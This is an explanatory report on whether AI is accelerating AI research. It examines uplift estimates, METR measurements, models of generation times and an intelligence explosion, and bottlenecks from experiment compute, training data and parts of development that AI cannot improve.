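The laboratory with harder problems gets the same growing help from AI and has kept hiring and buying chips. Its research effort grows sixfold a year, and it needs all of that growth to triple its efficiency each year. If the uplift from AI stopped growing, its efficiency would soon only double each year. Someone who looked only at the laboratory's results might miss this and conclude that AI was useless for research.

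The trend line measures the growth of efficiency, which depends on the growth of staff and chips, the growth of the uplift from AI, and λ/β. A steady line therefore can't show whether AI's contribution is zero, large or growing. If staff and chips have kept growing at the same pace, a steady line counts against the claim that feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, because feedback that strong should eventually bend the line upwards. The bend would be very slow, though, if feedback were only just above the threshold.

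### Cotra's estimate of the uplift behind a doubling

The same reasoning applies when progress speeds up, because overall progress accelerates by less than AI's contribution grows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates in three steps that AI must be speeding up researchers about tenfold for that to happen.

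Cotra begins with effective compute, whose growth on a logarithmic scale is the sum of the growth in algorithmic efficiency and the growth in training compute. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. If the total doubles to 4 and training compute still contributes 1, efficiency has to contribute 3, three times as much as before. If efficiency had been supplying two thirds of the growth, the same doubling would require it to improve 2.5 times as fast. She considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

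This step assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate. If that growth had also doubled, efficiency would need to improve only twice as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The result also depends on the starting figure. Lorica notes that METR's estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. With equal contributions from compute and efficiency, efficiency would need to improve only 1.8 times as fast.

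Next, Cotra estimates how much research labour faster algorithmic progress would require. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In the usual formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, progress is then proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making progress two to three times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

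Much of the argument depends on this squaring, and other assumptions change the result considerably. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses weights suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. The estimate for OpenAI gives labour even more weight. Laboratories may also have added computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become much faster would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips.

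The Cobb–Douglas function also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a more general function that allows other values. The higher the elasticity, the more easily labour can replace computing power. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast |
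|---|---|
| Cotra's case, with equal weights | 4 to 9 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 to 7.4 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.67 | 2.8 to 5.2 times |
| Computing power for experiments is also double its old path | 2 to 4.5 times |
| Elasticity of substitution of 2 | 3.3 to 6.1 times |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.5 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, even unlimited labour could not quite double the speed of algorithmic progress, because researchers would be waiting for experiments to run. If the two inputs are such poor substitutes, AI labour alone did not cause an acceleration of the size Cotra assumes. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

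Finally, Cotra accounts for the easier ideas that researchers have used up since the acceleration began. Staff numbers still grow at about their old rate, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. She argues that after several months it must be higher than the 4 to 9 times needed at the start, perhaps about 10 times.

In Jones's equation, the size of this correction depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year, λ/β is 1, and the faster pace has lasted five months. The necessary uplift then rises from 4 to 10 at the low end of Cotra's range, and from 9 to about 56 at the high end. If λ/β is 2, so that ideas get harder to find more slowly, it rises to about 6 and 22. If ideas don't get harder to find at all, there is no correction and the range stays at 4 to 9. Ten is therefore a plausible figure within a very wide range, and Cotra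 says that substantially more or less is possible.

The uplift in this argument is a gain in speed. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an uplift of 4 as one where a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour without it. Adding people would achieve much less. If λ for extra staff were 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many people to match a tenfold gain in speed.

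Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. But self-reports are weak evidence. Kwa cites a 2025 METR study in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about 20%.

Kwa's own estimate uses how much code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. If AI also makes other research tasks 1.3 times faster, the uplift is 3.2. If AI-written code is nearly twice as long as human code that does the same thing, the uplift is closer to 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

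With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as productive, and an uplift of 3.5 would double its productivity. Kwa's figures cover a period some months before METR finished its assessment, and they largely leave out help with choosing and interpreting experiments. They are compatible with an uplift of 10 in October, but only if uplift rose very quickly.

If Cotra is right about the size of the uplift, it also has to keep growing for the doubled pace to last. At the low end of her range, with λ/β at 1 and computing power following its previous trend, another year at that pace would require a ninefold rise in the uplift, from 10 to 90. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, treats a lasting doubled pace as the cautious case, in which research speeds up once and then not again. In Jones's equation, even this case requires the uplift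 to keep growing, because the pace would sink back towards its old rate if the uplift stopped at 10.

### What would count against feedback

The claim that steady progress is compatible with RSI, because AI may be offsetting harder problems, can be tested if people measure the inputs. The steady-state result then predicts how fast efficiency should grow without any help from AI. But if people invoke harder problems only after an expected acceleration fails to appear, no result could count against RSI, since they would treat faster progress as evidence for it and steady progress as compatible with it.

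Suppose λ/β was 1 before AI contributed to research, and staff and chips now raise research effort 2.7-fold a year. If efficiency also grows 2.7-fold a year, staff and chips can explain this growth without a growing contribution from AI. Now suppose hiring and chip purchases slow, and raise research effort only 1.5-fold a year. If AI is filling the gap, efficiency should keep growing 2.7-fold a year, which requires AI's contribution to research effort to rise 1.8-fold a year. If efficiency growth falls towards 1.5-fold instead, the claim that AI is filling the gap is wrong. This test takes several years because growth approaches its new rate gradually.

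Researchers have to estimate λ/β from a period before AI helped much. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how the ratio can be calculated from steady growth in efficiency and in research inputs. If AI was already contributing and researchers left it out of the inputs, they would attribute its work to people and chips, and would overestimate both the ratio and the growth expected without AI.

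Leaving out computing power has a similar effect. Eth and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, used the number of human researchers as their measure of research effort and found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing. If efficiency triples each year while staff grows 2.3-fold, the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.3, above the threshold for acceleration. If research effort also includes chips, which grow 3.3-fold and get a weight of two thirds, the ratio falls to 1.02, barely above the threshold.

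METR's researchers tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. In a reply to their assessment, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below 50% if the company increased its research computing power in proportion to the uplift. Such an increase would weaken the claim that AI is speeding up its own development, and the company's records could show whether it happened.

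Outsiders mostly lack such records. Cunningham and colleagues found little data even on the training compute of models released since 2024. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. The computing figures would help with the baseline, but AI's share of the work is harder to use because automating research does not necessarily speed it up.

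Researchers have to measure AI's uplift directly to tell whether harder problems are offsetting AI's help in a laboratory or AI is adding nothing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial of one way to do this. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

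Because everyone worked on the same problem, differences in difficulty can't obscure the gain. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether uplift keeps growing, and a series of results near 1 would count against the claim that it does. A laboratory could also test whether research is getting harder by giving some teams last year's model and checking whether they make slower progress on this year's problems than similar teams made a year earlier. However, a script's running time is easy to measure, and AI may help less with research whose results are harder to score.

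## How shorter intervals between generations turn equal gains into acceleration

Jones's equation assumes immediate feedback, so the same chips supply more AI labour as soon as efficiency rises. In practice, a better training method doesn't increase a laboratory's AI labour until someone has trained a model with it and put that model to work. Ord therefore replaces the continuous curve with steps, in which capability stays level until each feedback cycle is complete and then jumps. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they stand 30 metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. A continuous equation is accurate enough for steps that short, but in AI development a step can last months or years.

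In this model, Aₙ is capability after n trips around the loop, ΔAₙ is the gain from the next trip, and Tₙ is the generation time of the nth trip:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + ΔAₙ

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

The lower line gives tₙ, the date when the nth trip ends. A continuous equation contains only the speed of progress, so a larger gain and a shorter wait look the same in it. Here they are separate quantities, and either can raise the yearly rate. The table shows two laboratories that each start with a score of 100 and gain 10% in every generation.

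| Generation | Score | Fixed intervals | Yearly growth | Shrinking intervals | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 12 months | 10% | 12 months | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 12 months | 10% | 6 months | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 12 months | 10% | 3 months | 46% |

Self-improvement can therefore speed up progress even if no model is a bigger advance than the one before, as long as each successor arrives sooner. This is also true if every generation adds 10 points instead of 10%: with intervals of 12, 6 and 3 months, yearly growth rises from 10% to 19% to 38%.

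Shorter intervals accelerate progress only if the gain per generation doesn't shrink to match. If a six-month generation produced a gain of just 4.9%, two of them would compound to the old 10%, and the laboratory would progress no faster than before.

### When growth would reach infinity

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

ΣTₙ is finite, and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

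Capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed a fixed limit, however many generations take place.

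Whether the generation times have a finite total depends on how quickly they shrink. The table compares three patterns.

| Generation time of the nth trip, in years | Time for 10 trips | Time for 100 trips | Time for 1,000 trips | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | No finite time |
| 1/n | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | 7.5 years | No finite time |
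| 1/2ⁿ | Just under 1 year | Just under 1 year | Just under 1 year | 1 year |

If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the intervals are a year, six months, four months, three months and so on. They shrink towards zero, but each tenfold increase in the number of generations still takes another 2.3 years. If each generation adds 10% to capability, capability rises about 14,000-fold in the first 5.2 years. Its growth rate keeps climbing, but capability remains finite. If the nth generation instead takes 1/2ⁿ years, the intervals are six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into a year. Capability then reaches infinity by the end of that year, even if each generation adds only one point.

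The laboratory with shrinking intervals would be in the same position if its intervals kept halving, since 12, 6, 3 and all the later ones add up to 24 months. But the tenth generation would have to take about 17 hours, and the score would then be only 259. To reach 100 times its starting score, the laboratory would need 49 generations, and the last would have to take about a tenth of a microsecond.

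The reverse case has fixed intervals and growing gains. Suppose each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This growth is super-exponential, but capability never reaches infinity, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite time. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

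Whether growth would ever become infinite is a poor guide to its near-term speed. Ord compares two self-improvement loops. In the first, generation n takes time 1/n and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. In the second, generation n takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second loop reaches infinity in finite time, but if time is measured in years, that takes about a century. After 25 months, its capability has risen by about 2 points, while the first loop's has gone from 1 to a number with 620 digits.

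Past growth can't show whether capability will reach infinity in a finite time, because both conditions depend on all future generations. Growth rates can keep rising without this happening. If capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on, it rises about 310-fold in a year but remains finite at every future date. Doubling times can also shrink without generations getting shorter. If generations take 12 months each and multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 to 3. The shorter doubling time of METR's time horizon could likewise come from faster generations, larger gains or both.

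Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same conclusion by adding a delay to Jones's equation:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k · A(t−D))^λ

The constants c and k set the productivity of research and the amount of AI labour per unit of efficiency. AI labour now depends on the efficiency of models from a time D ago, because newer methods aren't yet in use, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current state of the art. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time. If r is above 1, growth still accelerates. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a hundredfold improvement becomes ten-thousandfold 6.4 months later. Without the delay, efficiency would reach infinity in about 17 months if it initially doubled roughly every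 four and a half months. The proof assumes that all feedback is delayed, so it doesn't cover a laboratory where some improvements take effect at once.

### Solomonoff's researchers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) imagined AIs that do computer science research and run on the chips they improve. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He argued that once these AIs matched the entire community of human computer scientists, they would double the size of the research community, and costs would halve every two years. Cheaper computers would then support more AI researchers, who would cut costs even faster.

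In Ord's retelling, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years.

Solomonoff's own version is continuous and depends on spending:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = a · c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, and a is set so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equivalent to the entire human community, and capability reaches infinity in about four and a half years. It takes 11 years at a tenth of that spending and about 21 and a half at a hundredth. Capability eventually reaches infinity with any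 positive amount of spending.

That result depends on two generous assumptions: that research never gets harder, and that buyers benefit from each fall in cost immediately, with no time needed to design chips or build factories. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer apply. He also noted that costs had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. His actual forecast for the 11-year case was that the research community would grow at least 100-fold.

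In the stepwise version, a minimum production time keeps speed from becoming infinite. Suppose no new generation of chips can arrive in less than six months. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months, six months and so on. After four years, when speed would otherwise have become infinite, it has risen 16-fold, and from then on it grows at a constant rate of fourfold a year.

### Why generation times have a floor

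Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, according to Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). He argues that retraining slows an acceleration without preventing it, because a laboratory can use more efficient methods to shorten its training runs. It would normally use a doubling of efficiency to train a more capable model, but it could instead train an equally capable one with half the computation, in half the time.

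Davidson roughly estimates that, once AI does all the research, efficiency has to double about five times before software progress runs twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the laboratory also has to use a sixth doubling to halve its training time. Retraining matters more if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of his simulations, capability reaches infinity in 5 months if improvements take effect immediately, in 10 months if the initial training run takes 30 days, and in 16 months if it takes 100 days.

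These simulations still reach infinity, unlike the equation of Li and colleagues, because Davidson lets training get faster without limit, while Li and colleagues hold the delay fixed. Training speed probably does have a limit, because a model learns through a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the last. Extra chips can make an update faster or base it on more data, but they can't carry out the whole series at once. Davidson acknowledges that retraining would slow progress much more if laboratories couldn't spread the work over enough chips.

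Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, probably by about 2027, because a very long run ties a developer to old methods and chips. A simple calculation gives about the same limit. If a developer has to finish by a certain date, a longer run does more computation but has to start earlier, with worse technology. The effective compute of a run of length d is then proportional to d · e^(−g·d), where g is the combined logarithmic growth rate of efficiency and of computing power per dollar. This is largest when d = 1/g. If efficiency grows threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold, g is 1.4 per year and the best length is 8.6 months.

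If efficiency grew ninefold a year instead, the best run length would fall to 4.8 months. Faster progress therefore gives developers a reason to shorten their runs, and some of the fall in generation time could come from this choice alone. But a useful run still needs a minimum amount of time, even if the calculated best length is shorter.

Experiments and manufacturing also take a minimum amount of time. Even if an AI designs a test quickly, researchers have to wait for a long training run to find out whether a new method still works late in the run. The slowest loops involve chip manufacturing. Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints the finest circuits on today's chips, and Ord estimates that developing a successor to it would take decades.

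Some loops take only seconds, such as when an agent rewrites its own harness and immediately starts using the new version. Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements soon if the model inside the harness stays the same, so its total gains would be finite. Davidson, however, thinks a very fast take-off could happen without retraining from scratch, through more efficient ways of running a model and improvements made after its main training. They disagree about how far capability can rise before a laboratory needs a new model, and neither offers a measurement.

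### Growth at the floor

Suppose that the laboratory with shrinking intervals can't get below three months. Its yearly growth rises from 10% to 21% to 46% and then stays there, as long as each generation still adds 10%. If each generation instead adds a fixed 10 points, capability rises linearly once intervals reach three months, by 40 points a year. Progress can still be fast with a floor on the interval. With generations of one week and gains of 10%, capability would grow about 142-fold a year.

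From this, Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might unfold. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. As generation times near their minimum, the growth rate rises more and more slowly, until capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before. Eventually capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. The ceiling could come from the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data, well before any limit on intelligence itself.

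Progress therefore runs at a constant rate in two cases in this sequence, when AI contributes nothing to research and, much faster, when AI does all of it. Full self-improvement at a constant rate could still be very dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made everything happen ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen each year without changing the shape of the curve.

A floor on generation time produces the fast exponential, with its constant growth rate, only if each generation also brings the same percentage gain. Ord considers equal percentage gains plausible but doesn't derive them. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows, each generation adds a smaller percentage, and progress slows even though the intervals stay the same. If r is above 1, as in the example from Li and colleagues with a three-month delay, the percentage gains keep growing and so does the growth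 rate. In all these cases, the floor rules out infinite progress in finite time.

The final levelling-off might come with little warning. In the standard equation for growth towards a ceiling K, the growth rate of capability A is proportional to 1 − A/K. If capability has been growing tenfold a year, then two years before it reaches half the ceiling, the growth rate is still within about 1% of its full value.

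### Why release dates are a poor substitute

Laboratories don't publish their generation times, but their model release dates are public. Epoch AI lists these dates with each model's ECI score. One ECI point corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute, so gaining the same number of points each year means effective compute grows at a constant percentage rate. The table covers OpenAI's main models after GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.0.

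| Model | Release date | Days since the model above | ECI gain | Gain as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 | 3.3 points | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 | 3.2 points | 13.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 2.2 points | 16.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 2.4 points | 11.3 points |

Up to April, each release brought a smaller gain, but the intervals between releases shortened enough that the yearly rate rose. A user who judged progress by the difference between one model and the next would have seen a slowdown. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval lengthened and the yearly rate fell again.

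Anthropic's Claude Opus models show a similar pattern on average. Between Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the average new version came out 93 days after the last and gained 3.5 points. From then until Opus 5 in July 2026, the averages were 61 days and 2.9 points. The interval shrank proportionally more than the gain, so the yearly rate rose from 13.6 points to 17.5.

Neither series is strong evidence of acceleration. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two or three points either side of most of these scores, which is as much as a typical gain. If the true score of Opus 4.5 were 1.1 points higher, the Opus models would have improved at the same rate in both periods. The rates also depend on which releases are included. The table omits GPT-5.3 Codex, as well as GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025 and scored slightly below GPT-5. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 by 28 days, and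 the gain between them equals a rate of 48 points per year.

Across all laboratories, record-setting releases became more frequent, but progress did not accelerate. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. From then until GPT-5's release in August 2025, a new record came every 66 days on average and added 2.7 points. From GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a new record came every 44 days and added 1.8 points. The rate was about 15 points a year in both periods because the smaller gains offset the shorter intervals.

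Release intervals can also shrink while generation times stay the same, because laboratories develop several models at once. Suppose a laboratory starts a nine-month project every three months. It releases a model every three months, but a newly finished model can help from the start only with projects that haven't begun, and the next of those will take another nine months. The feedback therefore takes at least nine months, three times the release interval. A generation can also be shorter than the gap between releases if a laboratory uses a model internally to build its successor and never releases it.

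Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. To show whether progress is accelerating, the reports would need to include the dates on which researchers began using each model and the successor it helped to build. They would also need to include the gain between the two models, since a shorter generation with a proportionally smaller gain leaves the yearly rate of progress unchanged.

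## Bottlenecks that can end an acceleration

A minimum training time limits how short generations can get. Other limits can reduce the gain from each generation. Better AI speeds up research only in combination with computing power for experiments, training data and whatever work still needs people. If one of these grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour, each improvement in AI may help research less than the one before. Progress can then stop accelerating and either settle at a constant rate or slow down.

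### Computing power for experiments

Two inputs, such as labour and computing power, are substitutes (elasticity of substitution above 1) if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements (elasticity below 1) if the scarcer one limits output however much there is of the other. The table shows how research output responds to extra labour when computing power is fixed and the two inputs start with equal weights.

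| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the output | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out when growth explodes in each case once AI can fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, growth explodes when λ is larger than β, as in Jones's equation. If it is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight must exceed β, so with equal weights λ must be more than twice β. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They find this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would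 then be enough to cause an explosion.

The elasticity estimate uses 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. The more easily a company can replace labour with chips, the more its computing power per employee should rise in response. In the baseline specification, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of computing went with a sixfold rise in computing power per employee. If this estimate is right, labour and computing power are substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

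The other specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Such experiments cost more as models grow, even if each calculation gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu measure computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under this specification, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve almost nothing.

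The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio changed over time, this would distort the results, though an error of the same factor throughout would not. The frontier estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The baseline result also falls to 0.89, low enough to indicate complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently.

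Even if researchers need the knowledge that frontier experiments provide, they may be able to get it from smaller ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A one-off gain like this would raise the limit on research effort but not remove it, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to sustain an acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on computing power as a bottleneck mixed, because researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. AI could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, or look for improvements that need no experiments at all.

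### Algorithms that need large training runs

Computing power may limit the loop in another way, if better algorithms help only in large training runs. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that pretraining algorithms became roughly 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible.

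Researchers took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, swapped its components for older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, reduced the computation needed 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for innovations they didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

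The missing gains seem to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a low accuracy target to 29-fold at a higher one. The advantage reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data adds 3.7-fold at that scale, and everything else adds 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better balance, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total when measured logarithmically. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about 20% of the gains to the transformer, although they noted that it might also have made scaling up more productive.

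Efficiency can therefore appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of identical modern transformers, each trained with more computing power than the last. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. If a laboratory's computing power stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too. Estimates of r that count this progress as the product of research would be too high for a loop running on fixed hardware.

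The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a network learns, so the 2023 figures rest on a long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs well than on scaling transformers, which may exaggerate the transformer's lead. The analysis ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

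Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales, and illustrate the resulting bottleneck with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the laboratory gets more compute. They also suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because their budgets kept growing. A laboratory with fixed compute would have reason to look for algorithms suited to smaller runs, as academic groups already do. AI systems could join that search, though nobody knows how much it would find.

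### Training data

Language models have learned mainly from text that people wrote, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. How much this would weaken the loop depends on where past gains came from. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms can make up for a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues quote Beren Millidge's opposing view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If Millidge is right, AI that improved only algorithms would be working on the smaller source of progress.

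AI can also produce training data, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes evidence that naively training models on their own output again and again leads to a plateau or even to worse models. Results are better when a model uses extra computation to improve its answers and its successor learns from the improved versions. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go this way, training only on games against itself.

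AlphaZero could learn from games against itself because it could tell who had won. Chan and colleagues say that today's models can similarly check their own attempts in mathematics and coding, but may need slow or expensive real-world tests in biology. AI research resembles coding in this respect, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pretraining text to give a one-time boost, while the tasks and feedback used in later training might be easier to automate. A data shortage may therefore slow some abilities long before it slows the ones needed to improve AI.

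### Growth spurts

The parts of AI development that AI can't improve can also end an acceleration, as in the "growth spurt" that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve and A₂ the efficiency of the other, their computing costs add up, and total efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A can't exceed A₁, however large A₂ becomes. Total efficiency can therefore at most double if the two processes start with equal costs. If the process that AI improves starts with 90% of the cost, total efficiency can increase at most tenfold.

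In the table, AI makes its process 2 times as efficient in the first year, 4 times in the second, then 8, 16 and 32 times. In the last column, people also improve the other process 1.5-fold every year.

| Year | Growth in AI's process | Total growth, from equal costs | Total growth, from a 90–10 split | The same split, with people improving the other process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.33-fold | 1.82-fold | 1.94-fold |
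| 2 | 4-fold | 1.33-fold | 2.59-fold | 3.29-fold |
| 3 | 8-fold | 1.11-fold | 1.86-fold | 3.59-fold |
| 4 | 16-fold | 1.01-fold | 1.13-fold | 2.12-fold |
| 5 | 32-fold | 1.00-fold | 1.01-fold | 1.56-fold |

With a 90–10 split, total growth speeds up in the second year and has almost stopped by the fifth. If people keep improving the other process, growth more than doubles from its ordinary rate of 1.5-fold a year, then returns to that rate. An observer in the second or third year would see a real acceleration but couldn't tell from the trend in total efficiency that it was about to end.

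The table optimistically assumes that AI's own process keeps improving ever faster. In the full model, that process speeds up only if AI gets more capable, and AI's capability depends on total efficiency. Once total efficiency stops rising, AI's contribution to research stops growing too.

An acceleration can also end because the process being improved is near its limit. If code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code would only run twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

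Cunningham and other researchers at METR found a similar pattern in July 2026, when they measured how well AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, and a more capable model could start another period of rapid gains by finding improvements that the previous model missed.

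### Narrow skills and broad capabilities

Even a loop that keeps accelerating might not accelerate progress in everything AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow skills feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve ever faster while progress in managing projects or treating patients stays steady.

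Algorithmic progress can accelerate without speeding up the growth of broad capabilities if equal gains in efficiency improve those capabilities less and less. Suppose efficiency doubles in one year and quadruples in the next. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises broad capabilities by 0.5% in the first year and by 0.25% in the second, broad capabilities grow 1.41-fold in both years (2^0.5 = 4^0.25), and most users see no acceleration.

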